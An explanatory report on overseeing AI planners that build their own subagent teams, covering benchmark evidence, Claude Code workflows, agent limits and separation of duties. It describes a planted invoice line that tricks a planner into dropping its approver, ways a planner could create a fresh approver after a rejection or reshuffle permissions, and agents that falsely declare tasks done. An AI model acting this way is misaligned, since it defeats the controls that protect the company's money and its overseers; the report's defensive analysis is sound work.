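# Oversight of AI systems that design their own team structure at runtime

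## What does it mean for an AI system to design its own team?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries the action out and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Engineers call this software the harness. It gives the model tools, which are functions such as searching the web, opening a file, running a command or sending a payment. The model can only request the use of a tool. When it requests a payment, for example, the harness either makes the payment or refuses.

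A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Instructions, earlier steps and tool results accumulate there, which causes problems on long jobs. *A harness for every task* (2026), by two engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three typical failures but gives no measurements of them. The model stops early and declares success, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It favours its own findings when it has to check them. It also drifts from the original goal, because each summary of the earlier work drops details, including instructions about what not to do. The engineers' remedy, now a common one, is to split the work among several agents, each with its own context window.

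An AI system designs its own team when the planner, rather than a person, decides during the task which subagents exist, what each may do and which of them checks the others. The planner (also called the orchestrator, lead agent or manager) is the agent that divides the task, and a subagent is an agent that another agent starts. Anthropic says that every subagent in Claude Code, its coding product, has its own context window, instructions, tool access and permissions, and works independently before returning its result.

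### Who holds the plan

The Claude Code documentation contains a handy way to sort these systems: Anthropic asks who holds the plan.

In the oldest arrangement, people design the team. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review system that sends every proposed change to separate subagents for security, test coverage, style and architecture, then merges their reports. People can specify this whole team before the first change arrives. The drawback is that designers tend to make such a team generic, because it has to handle every case it might meet.

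In the second arrangement, the planner decides turn by turn. It starts a subagent, reads the result, and only then decides whether to start another and what that one should do. Claude Code works this way by default. A complete design never exists during the task, only a history of what the planner has created so far.

In the third, the planner writes a program that creates the team. Anthropic added this to Claude Code in late May 2026 as "dynamic workflows". Claude writes a script for the task, and separate software runs the script, starts the subagents and keeps their intermediate results. Here the design exists as text that a person can read before it runs, but the text doesn't always determine the size of the team. One common pattern keeps starting agents until a round finds nothing new, so the number of agents depends on what they find.

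The boundaries are not entirely clear. AutoAgents, a research system from 2023, composed a new team for each task but then ran that team through a fixed workflow. Teams can also form with no planner at all. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, and they built their own tools and gradually specialised. In another, researchers asked swarms of agents to build a fantasy game. Some swarms had to form teams, some received prescribed roles, and some had a designated "CEO" that assigned the work. The type of organisation made little difference. Every version of the game was bad, so this is weak evidence about organisation in general, but it suggests that writing a role into a prompt does not necessarily change how the agents work.

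### A subagent in four parts

The clearest account of what a planner decides when it creates a subagent comes from Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*. They describe any agent as a list of four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, including what counts as success. C is the context, the background that the planner selects for this subagent. T is the set of tools, and M is the model that does the work. I and C determine what the subagent knows, while T and M determine what it can do. In the systems that the paper criticises, either a person fills in most of these parts beforehand or the subagent is just a copy of the planner with an empty context window. In AOrchestra, the planner fills in all four parts anew for each subtask.

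The planner can take only two actions. Delegate(Φ) starts a subagent with the given four parts, and Finish(y) ends the task with the answer y. The planner cannot open a file or a web page itself. After each Delegate, the harness runs model M with only the tools in T and shows it only I and C. The planner receives a short summary, any files the subagent produced and any error messages. Then it writes the next four-part description or stops. In the experiments, the planner had up to ten attempts, and each subagent had up to 50 steps.

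The planner designs the team, but people still chose the pool of models and the tools available on each benchmark.

What the planner tells its subagents still matters. One experiment varied only this context on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse, read files and reason over several steps. Subagents solved 86% of the tasks with no background, 84% with the planner's whole history, and 96% with a selection made by the planner. The gap is only five or six tasks, so its exact size is unreliable, but it supports the idea that a planner can help a subagent by withholding some information.

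The main comparison covered GAIA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (jobs on a Linux command line) and SWE-Bench-Verified (real bugs in open-source software). The baselines were ReAct, a plain single-agent loop; OpenHands, an open platform for agents; Mini-SWE, a minimal coding agent; and Claude Code, which in this test could start only subagents that people had defined beforehand. All of them had 500 steps. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model throughout, the percentages solved at the first attempt were these:

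| System | GAIA (165 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (70 tasks) | SWE-Bench-Verified (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | 80.00 | 52.86 | 82.00 |
| ReAct | 49.09 | 28.57 | 64.00 |
| OpenHands | 66.06 | 31.43 | 48.00 |
| Mini-SWE | 58.18 | 34.29 | 56.00 |
| Claude Code | not run | 32.86 | 22.00 |

These are large gains. Averaged over the three benchmarks, AOrchestra reached 71.62% and the best baseline, Mini-SWE, 49.49%. (The abstract advertises a relative improvement of 16.28%, which is hard to reconcile with the table.)

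AOrchestra's results are much less striking when other models run the subagents. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it led Mini-SWE on Terminal-Bench by 1.43 points, or one task out of 70, but scored 76 to Mini-SWE's 84 on SWE-Bench. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lead on Terminal-Bench was again one task. Gemini 3 Flash remained the planner in both cases, so the baselines were not compared with a team built entirely from their own model. Something in the set-up also probably lowered Claude Code's score on SWE-Bench, since a bare ReAct loop with the same model scored almost three times as high.

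A bigger problem is that the experiment gives little evidence about whether *runtime design* is what helps. ReAct and Mini-SWE are single agents, and the only baseline that the paper describes as having subagents is Claude Code, whose score is doubtful. The experiment therefore mostly compares a team with a single agent, not a team that the planner designed with a good team that people designed. Spending was also unequal. An average GAIA task cost $0.79 with AOrchestra and $0.07 with ReAct.

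*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compares single agents, fixed teams and teams that evolve on ten benchmarks under the same conditions, using GPT-4.1, now an old model. Five of the six multi-agent systems scored 2.56 to 11.29 points below the single agent and cost more for the accuracy they achieved. The difference between the sixth, EvoAgent, and the single agent was too small to show which was better. In a separate comparison on GAIA, a workflow that a model generated at runtime, in the style of Claude Code, scored 66.72%, more than 20 points above the best fixed team. This result favours runtime design, but the comparison was outside the controlled part of the study, and differences in the underlying systems could explain much of the gap.

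### The advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 22, 2026), by Diane Sarkis, advises many of the company's customers to fold their routers, planners and specialist subagents back into one main agent, even though Anthropic sells tools for building agent teams. The main agent starts with only short descriptions of its tools and skills (written instructions for a kind of task) and loads the full text when it needs it. In Anthropic's comparisons at several large companies, a single agent with this design frequently beat a team of subagents on quality, often at lower cost and with less delay.

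The reasons for merging a team of agents into one are mostly about handovers. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of Anthropic's advice against subagent sprawl, explains that every handover between agents is a summary, which loses information. One customer found the single agent about twice as fast as its team. Merging can also go wrong. In one customer-support example, the merged agent started to answer a question about delivery dates itself, whereas the earlier team would have looked up the date through the shipping specialist.

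This evidence is weak by research standards, because Anthropic does not name the customers and the article promotes the company's own migration kit. But an outside test suggests something similar. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, alone and as teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

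This conflicts with AOrchestra less than it may seem to. Sarkis mainly criticises teams that people design in advance, in which each department contributes a subagent and the team copies the company's organisation chart. Anthropic still recommends subagents when one agent's context gets so full that its performance measurably drops, when tasks can run in parallel, and when one agent struggles to pick the right tool or has conflicting instructions. A planner that builds teams at runtime could in principle apply those tests case by case and often build no team.

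The performance figures don't measure how permissions are divided among agents, which matters for oversight. Sarkis also lists "modular permissioning", which means giving different agents different permissions, among the things subagents are good for. Merging four agents into one may be faster and cheaper, but it also gives a single agent all their permissions.

### Four agents and a pile of invoices

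Suppose a company has 400 unpaid supplier invoices and asks an AI system to clear them. The planner looks at the folder and creates four subagents. In AOrchestra's terms, it might fill in the parts like this:

| Subagent | Instruction | Context | Tools | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Extract supplier, amount, due date and bank details | The invoice files | Open files | Small |
| Preparer | Match invoices to orders and draft payments | Reader's output, purchase orders | Search the accounts, write drafts | Medium |
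| Approver | Approve drafts that follow the payment policy | Drafts, payment policy | Mark a draft as approved | Large |
| Payer | Pay the approved drafts | Approved drafts | Bank transfer | Small |

Nobody at the company chose this team, though it looks like a sensible accounts department. In designing it, the planner made three kinds of decision that somebody ought to oversee.

The planner's first choice is which agents to create. It could have left out the approver because the amounts looked small, started ten payers to get through the pile faster, or used one agent for everything.

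The planner next decides what each agent may do. It might give the reader agent access to the bank system to look up some bank details that the agent has trouble with. If that access also allows transfers, an agent that reads documents written by outsiders can now move money. Its instructions still describe only reading, but its authority, meaning what the surrounding system lets it do, now includes making payments. Anthropic's engineers recommend barring agents that read untrusted public content from taking high-privilege actions, but when the planner designs the team, somebody has to make sure that it follows this recommendation.

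The approver in the table sees drafts and a policy, but never an invoice. If the reader copied a bank account number wrongly, the draft will look correct and the approver will approve it. None of AOrchestra's four parts is specifically for checking. The harness enforces the tool list, but the role of approver exists only in an instruction. How much protection the approval gives depends on what the planner chose to show the approver and whether the payer's tool refuses unapproved drafts.

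### Why a review before deployment misses the team

Companies normally review a system before they switch it on. This makes sense when the team is fixed, because the reviewer can go through each agent, ask why the one that approves payments cannot see the invoices, and have somebody change it. When a planner designs the team during the task, the team does not yet exist at the time of the review.

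A reviewer cannot check every possible team in advance because there are too many. Suppose the harness offers ten tools and three models. Each subagent can have any subset of the tools and one of the models, which gives 2^10 × 3 = 3,072 combinations, not counting differences in instructions or context. For four subagents that makes 3,072^4, or about 90 trillion. Most of those teams would be useless and a competent planner would never build them, but the reviewer cannot tell from the list of tools and models which ones it will build.

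Running the planner on sample backlogs and looking at the resulting teams helps, but the results can vary between runs. Sarkis advises running each task several times because, in one example that Cornelißen relays, a fault appeared in only one of two runs. Tests of an old planner also will not show how an upgrade changes the amount it delegates. When Ruan and colleagues trained a small model on about 2,000 recorded planning runs, its score on GAIA rose from 56.97% to 68.48%, and it made 56% more attempts, so an upgrade that improves the results can also change how much the planner delegates.

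The planner may also design the team after reading the material, which in the invoice case was written by suppliers. A supplier could add a line to an invoice claiming that urgent payments need no approval. If the planner treats that line as an instruction (an attack called prompt injection), it may build a team without an approver. A review done the month before could not have included that invoice.

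A reviewer can examine beforehand the parts that stay the same across all the teams: the planner's instructions, the catalogue of tools and models, and the limits that the harness enforces. That is worth doing, and it makes each entry more consequential. If the catalogue lets the planner give the bank transfer tool to any subagent, then whoever approves the catalogue has also approved letting a subagent assigned only to read make payments.

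## How do current agent frameworks let a model build a team?

Most coding agents can now start subagents, and some let the model write a program that starts hundreds of them. Anthropic has documented its version, the dynamic workflow in Claude Code, in particular detail. The accounts department's 400 unpaid invoices are a convenient example of a job for it.

### One workflow, from request to result

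A user can start a workflow by asking for one or by typing the keyword "ultracode". Claude then writes a short JavaScript program. The sample program in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* looks for missing login checks in the source files of a web application. Adapted to the invoices, such a program could look like this:

```javascript
const list = await agent('Find all invoices in the folder.', { schema: FILE_LIST })

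const readings = await pipeline(list.files, file =>
  agent(`Extract supplier, amount, due date and bank details from ${file}.`,
        { schema: INVOICE }))

const checks = await pipeline(readings.filter(Boolean), r =>
  agent(`Open ${r.file} and try to prove this reading wrong: ${JSON.stringify(r)}`,
        { schema: VERDICT }))

return checks.filter(Boolean)
```

FILE_LIST, INVOICE and VERDICT stand for schemas, which list the fields that an answer must contain. Once the user approves the launch (some settings skip this step), software called the runtime executes the program:

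1. `agent()` starts one subagent. It looks in the folder and returns 400 file names, which the runtime stores in the variable `list`.
2. `pipeline()` starts one subagent per item, so 400 readers each extract the details of one invoice. By default, up to 16 of them work at a time.
3. The second `pipeline()` starts a checker for each reading. The checker also gets the file name, so it can open the invoice, which the approver in the earlier accounts team could not do.
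4. `return` passes the verdicts to Claude.

That makes 801 subagents. Another function, `parallel()`, starts a set of separate tasks at the same time and waits for all of them to finish. The program cannot open files or run commands, so the subagents do all of that work.

The 400 readings stay in the program's variables, and only the verdicts enter Claude's context window. This keeps the window clear, but Claude won't notice if twenty suppliers suddenly share one bank account unless the program compares the accounts. A planner working turn by turn would have had the readings in its context window.

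A run pauses by itself only for permission prompts and usage limits, so people have few built-in chances to step in. Anyone who wants to approve the work between stages has to run each stage as a separate workflow, as Anthropic advises.

Failures can go unreported. If a reader fails permanently, the runtime substitutes an empty value and the program continues. The expression `filter(Boolean)`, which Anthropic's sample also uses, then deletes the empty values. Unless the program counts the missing results, the company could submit 400 invoices and get back 397 verdicts with no message about the other three. Claude Code's built-in research workflow handles a similar case better because its report lists a claim as unverified when a checker cannot check it.

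A subagent that stops producing output restarts from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt has no record of what the previous one did, but any files the previous one changed stay changed. Restarting is harmless if the subagent only reads information, but one that stalled just after sending a bank transfer might send it again unless the bank's software rejects duplicates.

Before version 2.1.210, an outsider could trigger this process by writing the keyword "ultracode" in a comment on a proposed code change, if other software relayed the comment into the conversation. The keyword now works only in a prompt that the user types. The old behaviour gave outsiders no new permissions, since the subagents' actions go through the session's usual checks, but it let them influence how Claude organised the work.

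### What the planner can choose for each subagent

AOrchestra's four parts (instruction, context, tools and model) have counterparts in Claude Code. Claude can also set the format of a subagent's answer and give the subagent its own copy of the files. Some settings come from the program or the call that starts the subagent, and others come from a definition file, which Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes.

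| Choice | How Claude makes it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt for this task, plus any standing instructions in the definition file |
| Context | Whatever Claude writes into the prompt; the subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, but usually loads the project's instruction files |
| Tools | A list in the definition file; without a list, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents |
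| Model | Named for this call or in the definition file; otherwise usually the model of the agent that started it |
| Output format | A schema |
| Copy of the files | A worktree, which is a separate working copy of a code repository |

The harness enforces an output schema, and the call fails if a subagent hasn't produced a valid answer after five attempts. The schema controls only the answer's form. It can require a bank account number but can't show whether the number is right, and a text field can still contain whatever a supplier wrote. In the program above, that text goes straight into the checker's prompt.

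A worktree prevents two agents from overwriting each other's edits, and Claude Code blocks shell commands that would run in the main copy instead of the worktree. But a worktree separates only files, so two agents making payments from separate worktrees still draw on the same bank account.

If Claude picks a model that is not on a company's list of permitted models, Claude Code substitutes another. A planner that picks its strongest model as the checker may therefore get a weaker one.

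### Which patterns Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's engineers describe six patterns that Claude can combine when it writes a workflow. In classify-and-act, one agent sorts the items and the program sends each to a suitable specialist. Invoices and credit notes, for example, go to different agents. Fan-out-and-synthesise runs an agent on each item and then merges the results. Loop-until-done keeps starting agents until a stop condition holds, which is useful when the amount of work is unknown.

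In the remaining patterns, agents judge work. Generate-and-filter produces many candidates and keeps the best. In a tournament, several agents attempt the same task in different ways and a judge compares the results in pairs, because the engineers consider comparisons more reliable than absolute scores. In adversarial verification, a separate agent uses a list of criteria to look for faults in each agent's output.

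The best-known use of adversarial verification is the conversion of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. The job produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust in eleven days, and 99.8% of Bun's existing tests passed. But Bun already had a large test suite, and a further workflow kept fixing the code until it ran without errors, so the result is weak evidence of how well the reviewers would have done alone. An accounts department would probably have to rely more on the reviewers, because most have no comparable tests for their invoices.

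The evidence a checker reads matters as much as having a checker. For debugging, the engineers suggest that separate agents form theories from different evidence, such as logs, source files and data. Likewise, in payments, a checker that reopens the invoice can catch a copying mistake. To catch a forged invoice with a false account number, it has to look at something else, such as the account the company last used for that supplier.

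The engineers' "quarantine" rule bars agents that read untrusted content from taking high-privilege actions. In the invoice case, the agents that read the invoices would have no access to the bank, and a separate agent that makes the payments would receive only the extracted fields.

Claude chooses whether to write any of these patterns into the program. Once the program contains a checker for every item, though, the runtime starts every checker, whereas a planner that only agreed to check items as it worked could forget halfway through. Quarantine is less secure because it depends on which tools the readers actually get. If Claude writes "do not make payments" in their prompts but still gives them a payment tool, the quarantine relies on them following the instruction.

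### Subagents, nested subagents and agent teams

By default, Claude Code has Claude start subagents turn by turn, without a program. Claude can also start a fork on its own, which is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation and the same tools and instructions. Claude has much less to explain to a fork, but a fork is probably a poor choice for checking work because it has already read all the reasoning behind it.

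Subagents can also start subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation by default. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a verifier for each problem it finds. In an interactive terminal session, the top-level subagent waits for all the subagents below it and returns one summary. The user can see the whole tree while it runs, but the planner gets only the summary. In Claude Code, subagents at the lowest layer don't get the tool that starts subagents. No subagent gets the tool that starts workflows, so a subagent cannot launch a thousand-agent run.

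A definition file can limit the shape of such a tree by listing which types of subagent an agent may start, for instance only "worker" and "researcher". Claude Code enforces that list when the agent runs the main conversation. When the same agent runs as a subagent, Claude Code ignores the list and lets the agent start any type, though a manager who reads the file would reasonably believe that the restriction still applies.

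Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* calls agent teams experimental, and they are off by default. A lead session starts teammates, each of which is a full Claude Code session. The teammates share a task list, pick up tasks themselves and message one another directly, so one can change another's approach without going through the lead. With ordinary subagents, most information passes through the agent that started them.

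After someone enables the feature, Claude can form a team without the user requesting one. Claude sometimes names a subagent so that it can message that subagent later, and a named subagent usually starts as a teammate. Claude Code does not ask the user to confirm this.

If the lead of one of these teams is in plan mode, a new teammate can only read until it has sent the lead a plan for approval. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. An organisation chart of the team would therefore be misleading, because it would show the lead as a manager who approves plans. Some protection remains, since the teammate's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission prompts.

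Users also build larger hierarchies out of ordinary sessions. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes a company with one human and an orchestrator for each product or area, such as customer support. Another orchestrator above them passes on new work and follows up on stalled work. Each orchestrator hands tasks to "owner" agents with their own worktrees, and fresh agents review the code. One product received 2,028 commits (saved code changes) in two weeks, more than in the previous five years. Commit counts don't measure quality, however, and the model changed during the period. A limit on subagent layers within one session doesn't restrict this hierarchy, because it is made of separate sessions that message each other.

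### New roles that take effect within seconds

A definition file is a short text with the subagent's name, a description of when to use it, optional settings and standing instructions. Claude Code watches the folders that hold these files. When a person or Claude adds or edits one, Claude Code detects the change within a few seconds and uses the new version for the next delegation, without a restart. In its introduction, Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to write the file.

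A restart is still needed if the folder did not exist when the session started, if the user attached it from an additional directory, or if the session started with slash commands disabled.

This is convenient, but it weakens a review of the catalogue before deployment, because Claude could be using a different set of roles minutes after somebody approves one. A company can deploy definitions centrally, and these override local ones with the same name. This protects the "approver" definition from edits, but it doesn't by itself stop Claude from writing a new definition called "approver-2" and using that instead.

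A misspelled setting can also give a subagent more tools than intended. Claude Code ignores any setting whose name it does not recognise and reports the problem only in a debug log. If somebody types `tool` instead of `tools`, Claude Code treats the file as having no tool list and gives the subagent every tool available to subagents, so one meant only to read files could also edit them.

### Codex, Deep Agents and OpenClaw

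Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs more prompting to delegate. Local versions start subagents when the user asks, or when the project's instruction file or a skill calls for it. In ChatGPT Work, which runs on OpenAI's machines, the model may also delegate without being asked at the "Ultra" setting. OpenAI recommends starting with parallel work that mostly involves reading, because agents that edit the same code at the same time can interfere with each other.

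As in Claude Code, people can define roles in files and give each one a model, instructions and a sandbox that limits what its commands can access. One of OpenAI's examples is a debugger that reproduces a fault in a web browser. Its instructions forbid it to edit the application, but its sandbox doesn't enforce that rule. The sandbox lets the debugger write in the workspace, presumably so that it can save screenshots.

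LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has adopted almost the same mechanism as Anthropic. Runkle, Francis and Lovell (2026) explain in *Introducing Dynamic Subagents in Deep Agents* that the model writes JavaScript and a small interpreter runs it. The function `task()` starts a subagent with a description of the job, a type and, optionally, a schema for the answer. They list the same six patterns and credit Anthropic with popularising them.

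Runkle and colleagues' main argument for using a program is coverage. A loop goes through all 500 items on a list, whereas a model that starts subagents one by one may stop early. That is a good reason to use a loop, but they overstate it when they call the coverage a structural guarantee. The loop guarantees that the program makes 500 calls, but not that it gets 500 usable answers or that the first agent put all the relevant items on the list.

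In Deep Agents, the developer sets up specialised types of subagent in advance, each with a name, a description and instructions. The framework also has a built-in general-purpose type. The model then decides which types to use, how many subagents to start and in what order.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, allows the deepest nesting of the four. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, subagents can start further subagents down to a fifth layer. Results travel up one layer at a time, and each agent sees reports only from its direct children. A warning from the bottom layer could be lost in any of the four rounds of summarising before it reaches the main agent. OpenClaw handles stopping agents better than reporting from them, because cancelling one agent also cancels every agent below it.

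### Which limits are enforced

The table shows the default limits in the products' current documentation. "Enforced" means the software blocks anything beyond the limit. "Advisory" means the model or the user receives a suggestion.

| Limit | Where | Default | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | Claude Code subagents | 3 layers | Enforced |
| Nesting depth | Claude Code agent teams | Teammates cannot start teammates | Enforced |
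| Nesting depth | OpenClaw | 5 layers | Enforced |
| Simultaneous agents | Claude Code subagents | 20 per session | Enforced, except with ultracode on |
| Simultaneous agents | Claude Code workflows | 16 per run | Enforced |
| Simultaneous agents | Codex | Chosen by Codex unless the user sets a number | Enforced |
| Simultaneous agents | OpenClaw | 8 running children per agent | Enforced |
| Children per agent | OpenClaw | 5 active | Enforced |
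| Agents per run | Claude Code workflows | 1,000 | Enforced |
| Items per `parallel()` or `pipeline()` call | Claude Code workflows | 4,096 | Enforced |
| Size guideline | Claude Code workflows | Fewer than 10 agents (fewer than 5 on the Pro plan) | Advisory |
| Team size | Claude Code agent teams | 3 to 5 teammates | Advisory |
| Large-run warning | Claude Code workflows | More than 25 agents or 1.5 million projected tokens | Advisory |

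Users can change many of these numbers. They can raise the limit for a workflow to as many as 256 simultaneous agents, and they can set OpenClaw to allow up to 20 active children per agent. Claude Code sets no limit on the total number of subagents over a session, and agent teams have no maximum size.

Defaults also change between versions. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an older version of the Codex documentation, listed a setting for nesting depth, and OpenAI's example from that time allowed six threads and one layer of subagents. The newer documentation lists no depth setting. Anthropic, by contrast, tightened its size guideline, which was "unrestricted" before version 2.1.219.

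Some enforced limits have gaps. The "ultracode" setting, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, turns off both the limit of 20 simultaneous subagents and the large-run warning. The limits on workflows still apply. An administrator can forbid ultracode only by turning off workflows altogether. Even without ultracode, more than 20 subagents can run at once, because Claude can resume finished subagents without a check against the limit.

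It also matters what a limit counts. Claude Code's 20 covers a whole session, including nested subagents. OpenClaw's five applies to each agent separately, so the main agent can have five children, each of those can have five more, and so on through five layers:

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active subagents

Nobody is likely to want such a team, but the limits alone would allow it.

### What a limit on numbers cannot prevent

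These limits mainly exist to prevent runaway costs. The cap of 1,000 agents is useful because it eventually stops a faulty loop that keeps starting them, but it limits spending only loosely. The large-run warning's thresholds correspond to 60,000 tokens (pieces of text, each roughly a short word) per agent. At that rate, 1,000 agents would use 60 million tokens, 40 times the level that triggers the warning. The cap also resets with each run, and one request under ultracode can lead to several runs in a row.

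The limits in the table restrict the number of agents and layers, not what each agent can do, so a badly designed team can stay well within all of them. The four-agent accounts team from earlier is small enough even for the Pro plan's guideline, but its approver never sees an invoice, and the planner could give its reader access to bank transfers.

Limits on the number of agents can discourage checking, because checkers count towards the limit like any other agent. The workflow for 400 invoices needs 801 subagents, which is within the cap of 1,000. With two checkers per invoice, as in the Bun project, it would need 1,201, so Claude would have to split the job into several runs, give each agent a batch of invoices or drop some of the checkers. Under the default guideline of fewer than ten agents, the pressure to keep numbers down is much greater.

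## What does separation of duties require, and what breaks when the planner assigns the duties?

Organisations have long used separation of duties, a rule that no party can complete a sensitive operation alone. In an accounts department, for example, the person who drafts a payment can't also approve it. Capping the number of agents doesn't enforce this rule, because one agent could still take a payment from the invoice to the bank. A planner can quickly imitate the rule by creating a preparer and an approver, but the rule was developed for people and relies on facts about them that nobody previously needed to write down.

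### Two keys and a purchase order

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems, including separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so a single accident, deception or breach of trust isn't enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. The principle requires that no single failure gives access to both keys, but it does not require a human to hold each one, since programs can be key holders.

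David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duties into business computing in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, describe their example of a four-step purchase: placing the order, matching the invoice to the order, checking that the goods arrived and match the invoice, and authorising the payment. A buyer who could do all four steps could order from an invented supplier and pay it.

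Clark and Wilson also argued that separation of duties helps keep records consistent with the real world, which matters at least as much for AI systems as preventing fraud. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but it normally can't check whether the goods are in the warehouse. When different people carry out the steps, each of them compares the records with a different part of the world. The approver in the earlier accounts team adds no such check, because it reads only the payment policy and drafts that other agents wrote.

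Separation of duties is meant to deter fraud. Simon and Zurko (1997) write in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that one person who both creates and approves purchase orders can easily invent an order and pocket the money. If two people must be involved, the fraud requires a conspiracy, which is much more likely to be discovered.

Separation of duties is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. The control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, requires organisations to document which duties of individuals need separation and to set access permissions to match. The guidance, as given in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, aims to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", so AC-5 does not guarantee protection against parties who work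 together. The guidance also says that the people who administer access should not administer audits.

A company can't document the duties of agents that don't exist yet, but it can document which operations need separation, such as drafting, approving and transferring, and require every team to keep them separate. NIST has proposed security guidelines for AI systems, including multi-agent ones, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

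### Static, dynamic and history-based rules

The simplest version of the rule is static. Anyone who is allowed to prepare payments can never approve them, and the software enforces this when an administrator assigns roles. Simon and Zurko consider this version unrealistic because people in real offices cover for one another. Nash and Poland likewise describe a policy from commercial practice that lets people switch duties from one transaction to the next.

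A dynamic rule allows this flexibility, but its simplest form is weak because it only stops a person from using both roles at the same time. Li and colleagues point out that the same person can log in as preparer, draft the payment, log out, then log in again as approver and approve it. They conclude that such a rule serves least privilege rather than separation of duties. Least privilege is the principle that every user and program should have only the permissions the current job needs.

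A harness has the same weakness if it checks only that no single subagent has both the drafting tool and the approval tool. The planner can start one subagent to draft, then start another to approve once the first has finished.

The history-based version closes the hole for people by attaching the rule to the item instead of the login. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed giving each item a list of the permitted steps, which gradually becomes a record of who did them. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, works through a cheque:

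```
prepare • clerk
approve • supervisor
issue   • clerk
```

When Tom prepares the cheque, the software replaces "clerk" in the top line with "Tom". Dick approves it. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the software refuses, so Harry issues it instead. Tom may still issue cheques that other clerks prepared.

This is the best of the three versions for temporary agents because the record stays with the invoice after the agents are gone. But it works only if different names mean different parties. That holds for people like Tom and Harry, but a planner can create an agent with a new name whenever it needs one.

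Sandhu also allows a supervisor who has prepared a voucher to approve it when no other supervisor is available, provided a clerk agrees to take over the signature for the preparation. This is defensible among people because the clerk accepts responsibility for what the signature covers. A subagent that takes over a signature accepts no responsibility, so a harness that copied this exception would let a planner alter the record afterward to make the duties look separate.

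### The k-person rule

Li and colleagues give the rule an exact form. Let P = {p₁, …, pₙ} be the permissions that a task needs, and let perm(u) be the permissions of party u. A k-person rule, with 1 < k ≤ n, holds if every choice of k − 1 parties satisfies

perm(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perm(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ P

Separation of duties requires that no group of fewer than k parties has all the permissions the task needs. For k = 2, nobody can do the whole task alone.

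Their example applies a three-person rule to Clark and Wilson's purchase. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can check goods and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and in quality control, so he can match invoices and place orders. Carl, an engineer, can also place orders. None of them can complete a purchase alone, but the three-person rule still fails because Alice and Bob together have all four permissions and don't need Carl.

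Checking such a rule is computationally hard in general (coNP-complete) because the number of groups to examine can grow very quickly. A two-person rule is easy to check because the software only has to look at each party in turn to see whether any one of them has everything. A harness could run this check whenever a planner creates a subagent.

The formula covers only the permissions held at one moment. Suppose Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorise payments. Bob never has both permissions at once, so the two-person rule holds at every moment, yet he can now authorise payment for his own order. A planner that can change tool lists between steps can arrange this without anyone noticing a violation.

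The formula also starts from a finished list of parties, without asking who put them on it.

### What the rule takes for granted

Separation of duties assumes that the parties are distinct, that they cannot create one another, that somebody else assigns the roles, and that each party has something to lose. A planner that creates both the preparer and the approver weakens all four assumptions, some more than others.

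Even with people, it takes work to ensure that the parties are distinct. One employee may have several login accounts, and Simon and Zurko insist that duties be split between people, not accounts. Their own software could not guarantee that it had linked all of a person's accounts, so administrators had to ensure this by other means. It is easy to verify that agents have separate names and context windows, but whether they are separate parties depends on the failure. If the preparer misreads a digit, a new agent that opens the invoice has another chance to read it correctly. If the planner misunderstands the payment policy and writes the misunderstanding into both prompts, the two agents do not count as separate parties for that error. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots, whatever their prompts contain.

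The assumption that a second approver is hard to create fails outright. To get a second signature in an office, a dishonest manager has to persuade a colleague or hire someone, which is slow and leaves traces. A planner can create a second agent with one tool call. The new agent may also copy existing authority instead of dividing it, a distinction that *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures. If one approver rejects a request, the planner can create another and ask again.

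Saltzer and Schroeder recognized in 1975 why it matters who assigns the roles. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at file X, they wrote, one has to check O'Hara's current permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who has access to X, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Similarly, a planner that has no access to the bank may still control who does.

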